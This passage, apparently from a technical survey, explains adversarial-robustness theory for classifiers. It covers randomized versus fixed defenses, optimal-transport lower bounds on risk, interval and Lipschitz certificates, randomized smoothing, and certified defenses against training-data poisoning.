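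More generally, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that, for two categories, every randomized classifier has a fixed counterpart with an equal or lower worst-case risk. The fixed classifier flags an input whenever the randomized classifier's probability of flagging it exceeds a cutoff. The randomized classifier's worst-case risk is at least the average of the fixed classifiers' worst-case risks over all cutoffs between 0 and 1, so at least one cutoff gives a worst-case risk no higher than the randomized classifier's.

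The coin toss between f1 and f2 flags points below −1/2 or above +1/2 with probability 1/2, and never flags points in between. With a cutoff below 1/2, the fixed classifier flags both outer regions and has a worst-case risk of 1. With a cutoff of 1/2 or more, it flags nothing, so it is the same as f0 and has a risk of 1/2. The average of these two risks is 3/4, which equals the risk of the coin toss. Since f0 has a lower risk than the coin toss, a defender who can use f0 has no reason to toss the coin.

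The cutoff matters because a poorly chosen way of combining classifiers can do worse than drawing one at random. Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that a random draw is never worse than its worst member, and construct two linear classifiers whose summed scores give a fixed classifier worse than either. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) proposes another way to remove the randomness from classifiers that add noise to their inputs. Its method draws the noise many times in advance, fixes those draws, and takes a majority vote. The vote helps where the randomized classifier is right clearly more than half the time. It would not help with f1 and f2, because an odd number of fixed coin tosses gives one of them the majority on every input, and that classifier's worst-case risk is 1.

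Pinot and colleagues appear to prove the opposite, that some mixture beats any given fixed classifier even with two categories, but their attacker is penalized for every input changed or for the distance moved. In the two-classifier example, suppose the penalty for changing an input is 0.6 times the value of a mistake. Against the coin toss, a change raises the chance of a mistake by at most 1/2, so the attacker does better to change nothing and the risk stays at 1/4. Against f1, a change can turn a correct answer into a certain mistake, which is worth more than the penalty. If the score is the risk minus the attacker's penalties, as in their analysis, the coin toss scores 0.25 and no fixed classifier scores below 0.4. The argument with cutoffs fails here because the attacker incurs the full penalty for an attack that works only half the time.

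The two results therefore describe different attackers. If attacks carry no penalty and there are two categories, a defender gains from randomizing only when the better fixed classifier is missing from the defense set. This can easily happen in practice, because developers choose from networks of a particular design and a training algorithm finds only some of them.

With more than two categories, randomizing can help even if the defender may use every possible classifier. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five equally likely points, each in its own category, arranged in a ring. The attacker can move any two neighbors to a common location, but not two points that are further apart. A fixed classifier gives only one answer at each shared location, so it cannot protect both neighbors.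 It therefore protects at most two of the five points, and its risk is at least 3/5. A randomized classifier can answer with each neighbor's category half the time, which protects every point with probability 1/2 and lowers the risk to 1/2.

With only two categories, the points in such a ring would have to alternate between them, so the number of points would be even. A fixed classifier could then match the 1/2 by protecting every other point. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues show that the advantage of randomizing can come close to 1/2 for other arrangements with many categories.

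Similar results have appeared for strategic classification, where people change their own data to get a favorable decision. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) gives an example in which the defender may use only single-threshold classifiers, and an even mixture of two has a risk of 1/2, lower than any one of them achieves. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) studies a learner that updates over T rounds, and assumes that some classifier in the defense set makes no mistakes. If each person has at most Δ ways to change their data and d measures the richness of the defense set, a randomized learner can limit its expected mistakes to the order of the smaller of √(T d log Δ) and d Δ log Δ. In the worst case, no randomized learner can get below the order of the smaller of √(T d) and d Δ.

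## Harm that no classifier can prevent

In the two-classifier game, f0 flags nothing and has a risk of 1/2. No other classifier can do better against the same attacker, who can move every harmful point to 0, where the harmless points already lie. A classifier uses only the input, so it has to treat all points at 0 alike. Half of these points are harmful, so the classifier gets half of them wrong whether it flags them or not.

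The minimax risk over all classifiers depends only on the data and the attack set. It is a lower bound on the minimax risk over any narrower defense set.

### Pairs of cases the attacker can confuse

Suppose the attacker can alter a harmful case and a harmless case into the same input. A classifier that flags this input misclassifies the harmless case, and one that passes it misclassifies the harmful case. Randomizing does not help, because a classifier that flags the input with probability r misclassifies the harmless case with probability r and the harmful case with probability 1 − r, for a total of one expected mistake.

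To find a lower bound on the risk, an analyst pairs as many harmful cases as possible with harmless ones that the attacker can make look the same, without using any case twice. Suppose there are four harmful and four harmless cases, all equally likely. The attacker can make the first three harmful cases look the same as the first three harmless ones, respectively, but can't do this for any other pair. Every classifier then makes a mistake on at least one case in each of the three pairs, so its risk is at least 3/8.

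The rule against using a case twice keeps us from overstating the unavoidable risk. If the attacker can confuse one harmless case with all four harmful ones, the four confusable pairs all share that harmless case. A classifier can get that case wrong and the other seven right, for a risk of 1/8.

In both examples the defender can achieve the bound. Dénes Kőnig's theorem about graphs shows that this is always possible with finitely many equally likely cases in two classes. The largest number of non-overlapping confusable pairs equals the smallest number of cases whose removal leaves no confusable pair. The defender accepts errors on those cases and flags every input that the attacker could make from the remaining harmful ones. The attacker cannot turn any remaining harmless case into one of these inputs, so the classifier gets all the remaining cases right.

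The attacker can also use the pairs by turning both members of each pair into their shared input. This strategy works without any knowledge of the classifier, so the duality gap over all classifiers is zero.

### The least possible risk

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, extended this argument from finite lists of cases to probability distributions in general. Their Theorem 1 covers two equally common classes:

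least possible risk = (1 − C) / 2

Here C is an optimal transport cost, computed by matching harmful cases with harmless ones, with both classes given equal total weight. A match scores 0 if the attacker can alter both cases into the same input, and 1 otherwise. C is the lowest average score of any complete matching, which is the share of each class that the best matching leaves without a confusable partner.

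If the attacker cannot confuse any cases, C is 1 and the least possible risk is 0. In the two-classifier game, every case has a confusable partner in the other class, so C is 0 and the least possible risk is 1/2. With four cases per class and three separate confusable pairs, a quarter of each class has no partner, so C is 1/4 and the least possible risk is (1 − 1/4)/2 = 3/8, the same as before.

Bhagoji and colleagues also prove that some classifier achieves the minimum. This is consistent with the earlier threshold example, in which no threshold achieved the value of 0, because that example counted every input on the decision boundary as a mistake. If the classifier gives boundary inputs a definite answer instead, the defender can achieve a risk of 0 by flagging everything strictly above 1.

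When the attacker may move each case by at most ε, two cases are confusable if they lie no more than 2ε apart, because the attacker can move both to the midpoint. Dohmatob (2020), in *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness*, notes that the exact distance formula depends on such midpoints existing. The pixel-by-pixel average of two images is a midpoint, but two emails or two programs may not have one, in which case the analyst has to check directly whether the attacker can change both into the same input.

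*Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings* (Pydi and Jog, 2019) gives a shorter proof of the formula for distance limits. It also shows that the least possible risk is 1/2, meaning the defender can do no better than guess, exactly when one class can be rearranged into the other without moving any case by more than 2ε.

The least possible risk depends on whether the attacker can alter both classes. Suppose all harmless cases lie at 0, the harmful ones are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and ε is 3/4. An attacker who can alter both classes can move every case to 1/2, so the least possible risk is 1/2. Pydi and Jog give 3/8 for this example, which conflicts with their own theorem but is correct for an attacker who can alter only the harmful cases, such as a spammer who cannot alter legitimate mail. Such an attacker can hide the three quarters of harmful cases that lie within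 3/4 of 0 by moving them there, so C is 1/4.

A cruder bound uses only W, the smallest average distance between matched cases. The risk is at least (1 − W/(2ε))/2, because if the average distance is small, few matched pairs can be more than 2ε apart. In the two-classifier game, W and ε are both 1, so the bound is 1/4, while the true minimum is 1/2. Pydi and Jog say that bounds of this kind are often too loose to be useful in practice.

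All of these results assume that an altered case keeps its original label. Pydi and Jog contrast this with a definition that uses the correct label of the altered input. Under that definition, a classifier that always gives the correct label has a risk of 0, however large the limit. If a spammer rewrites a message until it matches a legitimate one word for word, passing it is a mistake under the original-label assumption, though it is arguably no longer spam. The bound is most meaningful when the altered input is still harmful, as with malware that still runs.

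### Two bell curves

The minimum risk has a simple formula when each class follows a bell curve (Gaussian distribution). Suppose a single measurement centers on −2 for harmless cases and +2 for harmful ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both classes. The best classifier flags everything above 0 and errs only when a case lies more than 2 from its center toward the other class, which gives a risk of 0.023. An attacker who can shift each measurement by up to 1 can move the centers to −1 and +1, which raises the minimum risk to 0.159. If the limit is 2, the attacker can make the two curves coincide, and the minimum risk is 0.5.

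In general, if each center lies s standard deviations from the midpoint and the attacker can move cases by up to ε standard deviations, then

least possible risk = Q(s − ε)

where Q(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t, and ε is at most s. Bhagoji and colleagues prove this by finding an attack and a classifier that give the same number. The attack shifts each class by a constant amount, and the classifier is linear, meaning that it compares a weighted sum of the measurements with a threshold.

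When each case has several measurements, this formula holds if the attacker's limit has the same shape as the spread of the data. The same classifier is then best whatever the size of the limit. Otherwise, the best classifier can depend on that size, and the defender may have to give up some accuracy on unaltered cases to gain accuracy under attack.

For example, suppose two independent measurements have standard deviation 1, and their means are ±2 and ±0.5, with the sign depending on the class. An attacker who can shift each measurement by up to 0.5 can remove all information about the class from the second one.

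| Classifier | Risk with no attack | Risk under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Best weighting of both measurements when nobody attacks | 2.0% | 7.3% |
| Stronger measurement only | 2.3% | 6.7% |

Under attack the defender does best to ignore the weaker measurement, even though it is useful when nobody tampers with it.

### Bounds for image collections

Bhagoji and colleagues computed the minimum for MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. From each they took 2,000 training images of class 3 and 2,000 of class 7, which in CIFAR-10 are cats and horses. They measured the Euclidean distance between each pair of images from opposite classes, marked the pairs no more than 2ε apart, and used a standard matching algorithm to find C.

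For comparison, networks were trained on attacked images and then attacked on the same data. Without an attack, they were 99.9% accurate on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 97% accurate on CIFAR-10. Under attack, their risk was higher than the minimum, and the gap grew with the attack's limit, especially on CIFAR-10. Training stopped converging at limits above 3.8 for MNIST, 4.8 for Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 for CIFAR-10. The true gaps may be larger, because a stronger attack could raise the networks' risk but would not change the minimum.

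A follow-up, *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* (Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues, 2021), used 5,000 training images per class and found that the minimum stays at zero up to a limit of about 3 for MNIST and 4 for CIFAR-10. At limits between 1.5 and 4, some classifier could therefore label all of those cats and horses correctly under any allowed attack, but the training method in the earlier experiment did not find one.

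These limits are large. Pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, so an attacker with a limit of 3 can turn nine pixels of an MNIST image from black to white, or change all 784 pixels by about 0.11 each.

When the limit applies to each pixel separately, the minimum harm is zero at almost every limit that Bhagoji and colleagues tried. On the two simpler datasets, it rises above zero only at 0.5, where the attacker can turn every image into the same uniform gray. On CIFAR-10, it rises above zero only at limits above 0.2, more than six times the limit of 8/255 used in the CIFAR-10 experiments with mixtures of networks.

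The minimum is zero at small limits because images of different things are far apart. Even modest differences in brightness add up over hundreds or thousands of pixels, so no two images from opposite classes are within 2ε of each other. A classifier that gives each input the label of the nearest stored image is then perfect on the sample, because an altered image is at most ε from its original and more than ε from every image of the other class. But this classifier has only memorized the sample, and it may do badly on new images.

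### Why a sample makes the minimum look too low

The defender cares about future cases, and the minimum on a sample tends to understate the minimum for the whole population. To see why, take the classifier f\* with the lowest worst-case risk for the population. Its worst-case risk on a random sample is sometimes higher and sometimes lower than its true risk, but equals it on average. The best classifier for the sample does at least as well on that sample as f\* does. Averaging over samples gives

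average of [ min over f of worst-case risk on the sample ] ≤ min over f of worst-case risk in the population

In the two-classifier game, the least risk on a small sample is on average well below the true minimum of 1/2. The attacker can confuse any harmful case with any harmless one, so the least risk on a sample is the share of the smaller class in it. With one case, this is always 0. With two cases, it is 1/2 if they come from different classes, which happens half the time, and 0 otherwise, so the average is 1/4. The average rises to 5/16 for four cases and about 0.46 for a hundred. In other games, the least risk on a single sample can also be above the true minimum by chance.

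That game has only three locations, so a sample soon covers them all, but images can differ in far more ways. In 2021 Bhagoji and colleagues found that the computed minimum rose as they added images, because more of them came within reach of each other. They also drew samples from two overlapping bell curves in 100 dimensions, where they could calculate the true minimum. When the attacker's limit was low, the samples contained no confusable pairs, even though the distributions overlapped. The error in the estimate grew with the number of dimensions. Dohmatob notes that the number of samples needed for a good estimate typically grows exponentially with the dimension.

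A computed minimum risk of zero on 10,000 photographs means only that a perfect defense exists for those photographs. The minimum risk on new photographs could be well above zero.

### More than two categories

With three or more categories, the calculation must account for larger groups of cases as well as pairs. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification...* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) assigns each case v a number q(v), the probability that the classifier names v's category correctly under the worst allowed attack. If the attacker can turn several cases from different categories into the same input, their q values add up to at most 1, because the probabilities of all answers to that input add up to 1. The least possible risk is 1 minus the highest average q that satisfies every such constraint. Finding that average is a linear program, a standard type of optimization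 problem.

Suppose three cases are equally likely and each belongs to its own category. If the attacker can move any two of them to the same input, but not all three, a randomized classifier can set every q to 1/2 by splitting its answer evenly between the two candidates at each shared input. This gives the least possible risk, 1/2. If the attacker can move all three to the same input, the values of q add up to at most 1 and the least possible risk is 2/3. A fixed classifier has a risk of at least 2/3 in both situations, so randomizing helps in the first, as it did with the ring of five points, but not in the second.

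The number of possible groups grows so fast that Dai and colleagues could not solve the full problem for ten categories. They ignored groups above a certain size, which removes constraints and can only lower the computed minimum, giving a lower bound. This is equivalent to giving the classifier a short list of categories that always includes the right one. For an upper bound, they used a theorem that guarantees that a fixed classifier of a certain quality exists. On the full ten-category training sets of MNIST and CIFAR-10, the two bounds nearly coincide at small limits. At a limit of 3 on CIFAR-10, adding about 3 million groups of three and 10 million groups of four did not change the lower bound.

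Trained networks had error rates far above these minimums. On 3,000 CIFAR-10 images of planes, birds and ships, adversarial training could not get the error rate much below 0.6 at a perturbation limit where the minimum was close to 0. Random guessing would give an error rate of 0.67.

Dai and colleagues also looked at models with certificates, which are proofs that no allowed attack can raise the risk above a stated number. The best such model for CIFAR-10 had a certified error rate of 0.6 at a limit of 1 and 0.8 at a limit of 2, while the computed minimum was 0 at both. The gap is probably exaggerated, because the certified rates come from a leaderboard, which would normally use test images, and the minimum is for training images. A certified rate can also be higher than the actual risk.

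### Losses other than the error rate

Developers usually train networks to minimize cross-entropy rather than the error rate. If a network gives the correct category a probability v, its cross-entropy loss is −log v, and its expected error is 1 − v when it draws its answer at random from its probabilities. Since −log v is never smaller than 1 − v, García Trillos and García Trillos point out that every lower bound on the error rate is also a lower bound on cross-entropy. This bound can be loose. In the two-classifier game, a classifier does best under cross-entropy by giving both answers a probability of 1/2, for a loss of log 2, or about 0.69, while the bound from the error rate is only 0.5.

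The best classifier can also differ between the two losses. In the earlier example, the attacker can confuse one harmless case with four harmful ones. To minimize errors, the defender always flags the shared inputs and accepts misclassifying the harmless case. Under cross-entropy, this would give an infinite loss, because the correct answer for the harmless case would have a probability of 0. The classifier that minimizes cross-entropy flags the shared inputs with probability 4/5.

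Bhagoji and colleagues (2021) give the exact minimum of cross-entropy for two classes. García Trillos and García Trillos extend this to any number of classes and to a wide range of convex losses, including a family that runs from the error rate to cross-entropy. They tested the method on 200 MNIST images of the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9. At small attack limits, ignoring groups of more than two classes made little difference, as in the experiments of Dai and colleagues. At large per-pixel limits, their solver did not finish for cross-entropy, but losses between the error rate and cross-entropy still gave tighter bounds than the error rate.

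### What a gap above the minimum can mean

Suppose a network's risk under attack is 0.6 and the computed minimum is 0. The network may be unable to represent a good enough classifier, or training may fail to find one that it can represent. If the 0.6 was measured on new images, the sample may also have been too small for the network to learn from or for the minimum to be accurate. Most of the experiments above rule out this last explanation by comparing the network with the minimum on the same training images.

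The loss function may contribute to the gap, since a network trained on cross-entropy might have a high error rate even if training works perfectly. In 2021 Bhagoji and colleagues tested this by comparing the networks' cross-entropy with the minimum possible. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST this gap was much smaller than the gap in error rate, but it did not disappear, and on CIFAR-10 it remained large. The choice of loss therefore explains at most part of the gap in error rate.

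On Fashion-MNIST at a limit of 5, increasing the network from 18 layers to 101 reduced the loss from 0.45 to 0.42, close to the minimum of 0.40. More than 15 alternative activation functions, the simple nonlinear functions inside a network, made no significant difference. Softening the training labels helped about as much as the larger network. The softened labels used the probabilities that the best possible classifier would assign, with a minimum probability for the correct class, instead of labeling an image as certainly a dress.

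| Cross-entropy on attacked Fashion-MNIST training images | Limit 4.6 | Limit 5.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary labels | 0.349 | 0.451 |
| Softened labels | 0.326 | 0.419 |
| Computed minimum | 0.305 | 0.401 |

The improvement from softened labels suggests that the network could represent a better classifier than the one ordinary training produced. But the evidence on network size is mixed. Dai and colleagues tried larger networks on three categories and found small improvements at low limits and none at higher ones.

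The obstacle may also be computational. Bhagoji and colleagues cite a result by Sébastien Bubeck and others that some tasks have a robust classifier that no efficient algorithm from a broad class can learn. On such a task, the least possible risk could be close to zero even though no defender with realistic computing power could achieve it.

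## Proving a limit on the damage to a given classifier

The network a defender has trained may have a worst-case risk far above the least possible risk for the task, so that minimum is a poor estimate of the network's own risk. Attacking the network shows how much harm one attack can do, but an untried attack might do more. To bound the harm from above, the defender needs a certificate, which is a proof that covers every attack in the attack set.

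Analysts usually prove this limit one input at a time. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) defines a verifier as a program that takes a classifier, an input and a limit on how much the input may change. The verifier either proves that no allowed change alters the classifier's answer, or returns "unknown". A complete verifier finds a change that alters the answer whenever one exists. An incomplete verifier may return "unknown" even when no allowed change alters the answer.

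A proof of this kind shows that an answer is stable, but the answer may still be wrong. In the two-classifier game, f1 misses the harmful points at +1, and it would still miss them after any move of up to 1. Certified accuracy therefore counts only the inputs that the classifier gets right and for which the verifier has a proof. For a fixed classifier, set of inputs and attack set,

certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under the attacks tried

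Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right under every allowed change, so it equals 1 minus the worst-case risk. It is at least the share of inputs with a proof of robustness, because those inputs withstand every allowed attack. It is at most the accuracy under attack, because an input that withstands every allowed attack also withstands the ones tried. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) therefore uses accuracy under attack as an upper bound on the share of inputs that a complete verifier could prove robust.

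A certificate for one classifier also gives an upper bound on the minimax risk of any defense set containing that classifier, because the best defense in the set does at least as well. A successful attack on one classifier does not give a lower bound on the minimax risk, since a different classifier in the set might withstand the attack.

### Passing intervals through a network

Interval bound propagation is the simplest way to certify a network. It starts with the range of values the attacker can give each input, works out the range of each neuron in the first layer, and continues layer by layer to the output.

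A network with two neurons is enough to show how this works:

h1 = max(0, x)

h2 = max(0, x − 1)

score = h1 − h2 − 1/2

The network flags x when the score is positive. The score is −1/2 for negative x, rises to +1/2 as x goes from 0 to 1, and stays at +1/2 for larger x. It is positive exactly when x is above 1/2, so this network is f2 from the two-classifier game.

Take a harmful point at +1 and an attacker who can move it by up to 0.3:

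1. The input x lies between 0.7 and 1.3.
2. So h1 lies between 0.7 and 1.3, and h2 lies between 0 and 0.3.
3. The score is at least 0.7 − 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.1 and at most 1.3 − 0 − 0.5 = 0.8.

The lower bound is negative, so the method proves nothing about this point. Yet the attacker cannot evade the network from this point, because the lowest score within reach is 0.2, at x = 0.7. The bound is too low because it combines the lowest h1, at x = 0.7, with the highest h2, at x = 1.3, and no single input produces both.

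When the limit ε is at most 1, the lower bound at +1 is 1/2 − 2ε. Intervals therefore certify this point only for limits below 1/4, although it is safe for all limits below 1/2. For the harmless points at 0, h2 stays at 0 and the intervals are exact. At a limit of 0.3, the method certifies the harmless points, which are half the data, but neither harmful group, so the certified accuracy is 1/2. The robust accuracy is 3/4, because f2 misses only the harmful points at −1.

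With more categories, the verifier has to compare the correct one with each of the others. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) counts an image as certified only when the lower bound on the correct category's lead over each of the others is positive. The bounds also get looser in deeper networks, because at each layer the verifier treats the ranges from the previous layer as independent.

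### The cost of an exact answer

A verifier can remove the slack by splitting the problem into cases. In the two-neuron network, h2 is zero when x is below 1 and active when x is above 1. Between 0.7 and 1, the score is x − 1/2, which is at least 0.2. Between 1 and 1.3, the score is 1/2. The score is positive in both cases, so no change of up to 0.3 can alter the classification of the point at +1.

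Each undecided neuron can double the number of cases, so fifty can give 2⁵⁰, or about a quadrillion. Modern complete verifiers use bounds that are quick to compute to settle many cases at once, and split only those that remain. This often reduces the running time a great deal, but it is still exponential in the worst case.

Brau and colleagues cite a proof by Guy Katz and others that complete verification is NP-complete for ordinary networks of neurons like these. The reason is that such neurons can encode logic. The problem 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies a list of clauses, such as "a or b or not c". Represent each variable by an input between 0 and 1, with 0 for false and 1 for true. For this clause, the neuron

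max(0, 1 − a − b − (1 − c))

is 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. To rule out values between 0 and 1, add the term x − max(0, 2x − 1) for each input x. This term is 0 when x is 0 or 1, and positive in between. The sum of all these terms is 0 exactly when the inputs are a solution to the formula.

Suppose the network flags every input with a positive sum, every variable starts at 1/2, and the attacker can move each variable by up to 1/2. The attacker can then avoid being flagged if and only if the formula has a solution. A complete verifier that was efficient on every network would therefore solve 3-SAT efficiently, and with it every other problem in NP.

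### Training for provability

Since exact verification can be so slow, some developers train networks that are easier to verify. For any one input,

loss under an attack ≤ worst-case loss ≤ loss computed from the intervals

Adversarial training lowers the damage that known attacks achieve, and early certified training lowered the proven limit on damage. Adversarial training tends to produce networks that resist attacks but whose robustness is hard to verify. Training on interval bounds gives networks that are easy to verify but less accurate. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) combines the two approaches in a method called AD-CERT. It first trains a teacher network on attacked images. A student network then learns to give each attacked image the answer that the teacher gives the clean original, while also keeping its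 interval loss low.

On CIFAR-10, with changes limited to 8/255 per pixel, the teacher kept 41.99% accuracy under attack. But a complete verifier given 1,000 seconds per image could not certify any of the first ten images that Melis and colleagues tried. For the student, the verifier certified 35.84% of images, and accuracy under attack was 36.69%. The student was less accurate on clean images, at 53.69% compared with the teacher's 73.55%.

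Results are sensitive to how the two losses are weighted. On TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs, Melis and colleagues gave the interval loss between 0.05% and 5% of the total weight. Lowering its weight improved accuracy on both clean and attacked images. Certified accuracy also improved at first, but fell sharply once the weight was lowered past a certain point. Networks trained with the crude intervals have consistently done better than those trained with more precise bounds, perhaps because precise bounds make the loss harder to minimize.

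Another approach is to limit how fast a network's scores can change. The Lipschitz constant of a score is the fastest rate at which it can change as the input moves. In the two-neuron network it is 1. The score at +1 is 1/2, so the attacker has to move the point by at least 1/2 to bring the score down to 0. Here the certificate is exact, and it takes only one run of the network. With several categories and changes measured by Euclidean distance, the certified radius is

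radius = lead of the top score over the next / (√2 × Lipschitz constant)

The constant is hard to find. A quick estimate multiplies the constants of the layers. In the two-neuron network each layer has a constant of √2, so the estimate is 2 and the certified radius at +1 shrinks to 1/4. The estimate is too large because it allows for h1 and h2 moving in opposite directions, which they never do. In an ordinary deep network the product is usually far too large to be useful, so designers build networks from layers whose constants are at most 1. They also have to train for a large lead, because a network with a small constant still gets a tiny radius if its lead is small.

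The constants of stacked blocks multiply, which is easy to overlook. In *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*, Dhar, Xia and colleagues (2026) build a network from blocks with constants of at most 2, state that the whole stack also has a constant of at most 2, and derive a certified radius from it. But two such blocks can together quadruple a change in the input, so the radius is too large unless something else limits the blocks.

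### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing treats the network as a black box. It takes an existing base classifier and creates a smoothed classifier, which adds random Gaussian noise to the input many times and returns the base classifier's most frequent answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the top answer has probability p, no change smaller than

radius = σ × z(p)

can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. Size here means Euclidean distance, and z(p) is the number that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. With noise of 0.5 and a top-answer probability of 0.9, z(p) is 1.28 and the radius is 0.64. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved this guarantee in 2019.

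The formula comes from treating the noisy copies as a cloud around the input. The base classifier gives the top answer on 90% of the cloud, and the attacker moves the cloud to make that answer lose votes as quickly as possible. In the worst case, a flat boundary separates the top answer from all the others. The boundary must be 1.28 standard deviations, or 0.64, from the center to cut off 10% of the cloud. If the attacker moves the input 0.64 straight toward the boundary, half of the cloud crosses it and the vote is tied. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, implies that no other arrangement of the answers makes the top answer lose votes faster.

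Smoothing gives the exact radius for f2, whose boundary is a single point on the line. For a harmful point at +1 and noise of 0.5, f2 flags noisy copies with probability 0.84. This gives z(p) = 1 and a radius of 1/2, which is the true distance to the boundary.

Nobody knows p exactly for a large network, so the defender has to estimate it. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) starts with 100 noisy copies and uses 10,000 more for the estimate. A Clopper–Pearson interval gives a lower limit for p that is too high at most 0.1% of the time. If 9,000 of the 10,000 copies get the top answer, this limit is about 0.890, and the certified radius is 0.61 instead of the 0.64 that p = 0.9 would give. Across 1,000 images, the defender should expect at most one false certificate.

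The number of copies also caps the certified radius. Even if all 10,000 copies get the same answer, the lower limit for p is only 0.9993, so with noise of 0.5 the radius cannot exceed about 1.6. With 100 copies the cap is 0.75. The guarantee applies to the most probable answer over all possible noise. A deployed system votes over finitely many copies, so it can occasionally return a different answer.

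More noise allows larger radii but makes images harder to recognize. Dhar and colleagues list these certified accuracies for ordinary smoothing on CIFAR-10:

| Noise σ | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 75.3% | 60.2% | 43.4% | 26.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 65.2% | 54.1% | 41.3% | 32.4% | 23.2% | 9.3% |

The lower noise level is better up to a radius of 0.5, and the higher one is better beyond that.

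These radii are small compared with the changes a per-pixel limit allows. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 color values. Changing each by 8/255 moves the image a Euclidean distance of 1.74, so a certificate with a radius of 0.5 does not cover that change.

For the same reason, a certificate for one kind of change and an attack of another kind do not give lower and upper bounds on the same number. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) reports a network with a certified accuracy of 70.6% for Euclidean changes of up to 36/255, and an accuracy of 21.0% under attacks that change each pixel by up to 8/255. The certified figure can be higher than the attacked one because the two refer to different attack sets.

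### The interval on CIFAR-10

The most common test of robustness allows changes of up to 8/255 per pixel on CIFAR-10. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 98 networks published between 2018 and 2024, taken from a public leaderboard for this test. The most robust one labels 93.6% of clean images correctly and keeps 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks.

The highest certified accuracy at the same limit appears to be 41.78%, from Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models*. They added 10 million artificial images to the training data for SortNet, a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 that had reached 40.39% in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022). *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) still calls methods of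 this type the "unquestioned state-of-the-art" at 8/255. The best result for any other type in Melis and colleagues' comparison is their own 35.84%.

The two records are 33.5 percentage points apart, but they belong to different networks. The interval for a single network can be much narrower or wider:

| Network, limit 8/255 | Clean | Certified | Under attack | Width in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
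| Interval training | 48.9% | 35.3% | 35.4% | 0.1 |
| AD-CERT student | 53.69% | 35.84% | 36.69% | 0.85 |
| AD-CERT teacher | 73.55% | about 0% | 41.99% | about 42 |

The first row comes from the 2025 comparison that includes the 70.6% certificate. For the two networks trained for provability, the worst-case risk is about 64%, known to within a percentage point. The leaderboard's best network has 75.28% accuracy under attack, but it has no certificate, so the proven lower limit on its robust accuracy is 0.

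The narrow intervals also show that the attacks came within a point of the strongest possible attack on these networks. The attacks may fall further short on a network where the verifier fails, since whatever makes a network hard to analyze could also make the best attack hard to find.

A defender who insists on proof gives up a lot of accuracy. SortNet is right on 54.75% of clean images, which is lower than the accuracy of the leaderboard's best network under AutoAttack. Choosing SortNet makes sense only if the defender thinks a future attack could bring the other network's accuracy below 41.78%.

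SortNet's certificate shows that its worst-case risk on the test images is at most 58.2%, so the game's minimax risk over all classifiers is no higher than that. The matching calculations on cats and horses gave a lower bound of zero at this limit. As far as researchers can prove, the minimax risk could therefore lie almost anywhere between 0 and 58.2%.

### Certificates for poisoned training data

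A poisoning attack changes the classifier itself, so a certificate has to cover every classifier the attacker could cause the defender to train. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) assumes that the attacker adds false examples to a clean training set, in a ratio of ε false examples to each clean one. The defender removes outliers, such as points too far from the center of their category, then trains on the rest.

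Pick any classifier f that the defender could have trained. The loss of the classifier that the defender actually trains is then, approximately, at most

average loss of f on the clean data + ε × highest loss of f on any point that passes the filter

The loss of any classifier f on the poisoned training set is at most its loss on the clean examples plus, for each false example, the highest loss f can have on a point that passes the filter. Training picks the classifier with the lowest loss on that set, so the trained classifier's loss there is no higher than f's. Because losses are never negative, its loss on the clean examples alone is within the same limit. For example, suppose some f has an average loss of 0.10 on the clean data and a loss of at most 2 on any point that passes the filter. If an attacker adds false examples equal to 3% of the clean data, the trained classifier's average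 loss on the clean data is at most 0.10 + 0.03 × 2 = 0.16.

The classifier f that minimizes the sum gives the best bound. The algorithm searches for it by starting with some classifier, finding the point that passes the filter and has the highest loss, adjusting the classifier to reduce that loss, and repeating. The points it finds along the way also form a candidate attack. As in the earlier minimax argument, the classifier gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss and the attack gives a lower bound. If training on the clean data plus these points produces nearly as much loss as the upper bound allows, then no attack in the set can do much more damage and the bound is nearly tight.

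Steinhardt and colleagues found that the effect of poisoning varied greatly between datasets. Image classifiers that distinguished the digit 1 from 7, or dogs from fish, withstood it well even with a simple filter. On film reviews, adding 3% false examples raised the error rate from 12% to 23%.

The bound is approximate because it assumes that the training set is large enough for the loss on clean training data to match the loss on new data, and that any clean examples the filter removes have little effect on the classifier. The method also requires a convex loss, as in many linear classifiers, so it does not cover deep networks trained end to end. In the simplest version, the filter is fixed in advance. If the defender instead computes the centers of the categories from poisoned data, the attacker can shift the filter too. Steinhardt and colleagues recommend the method for comparing defenses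 at the design stage and do not offer it as a guarantee for a deployed system.

### Certificates for language models

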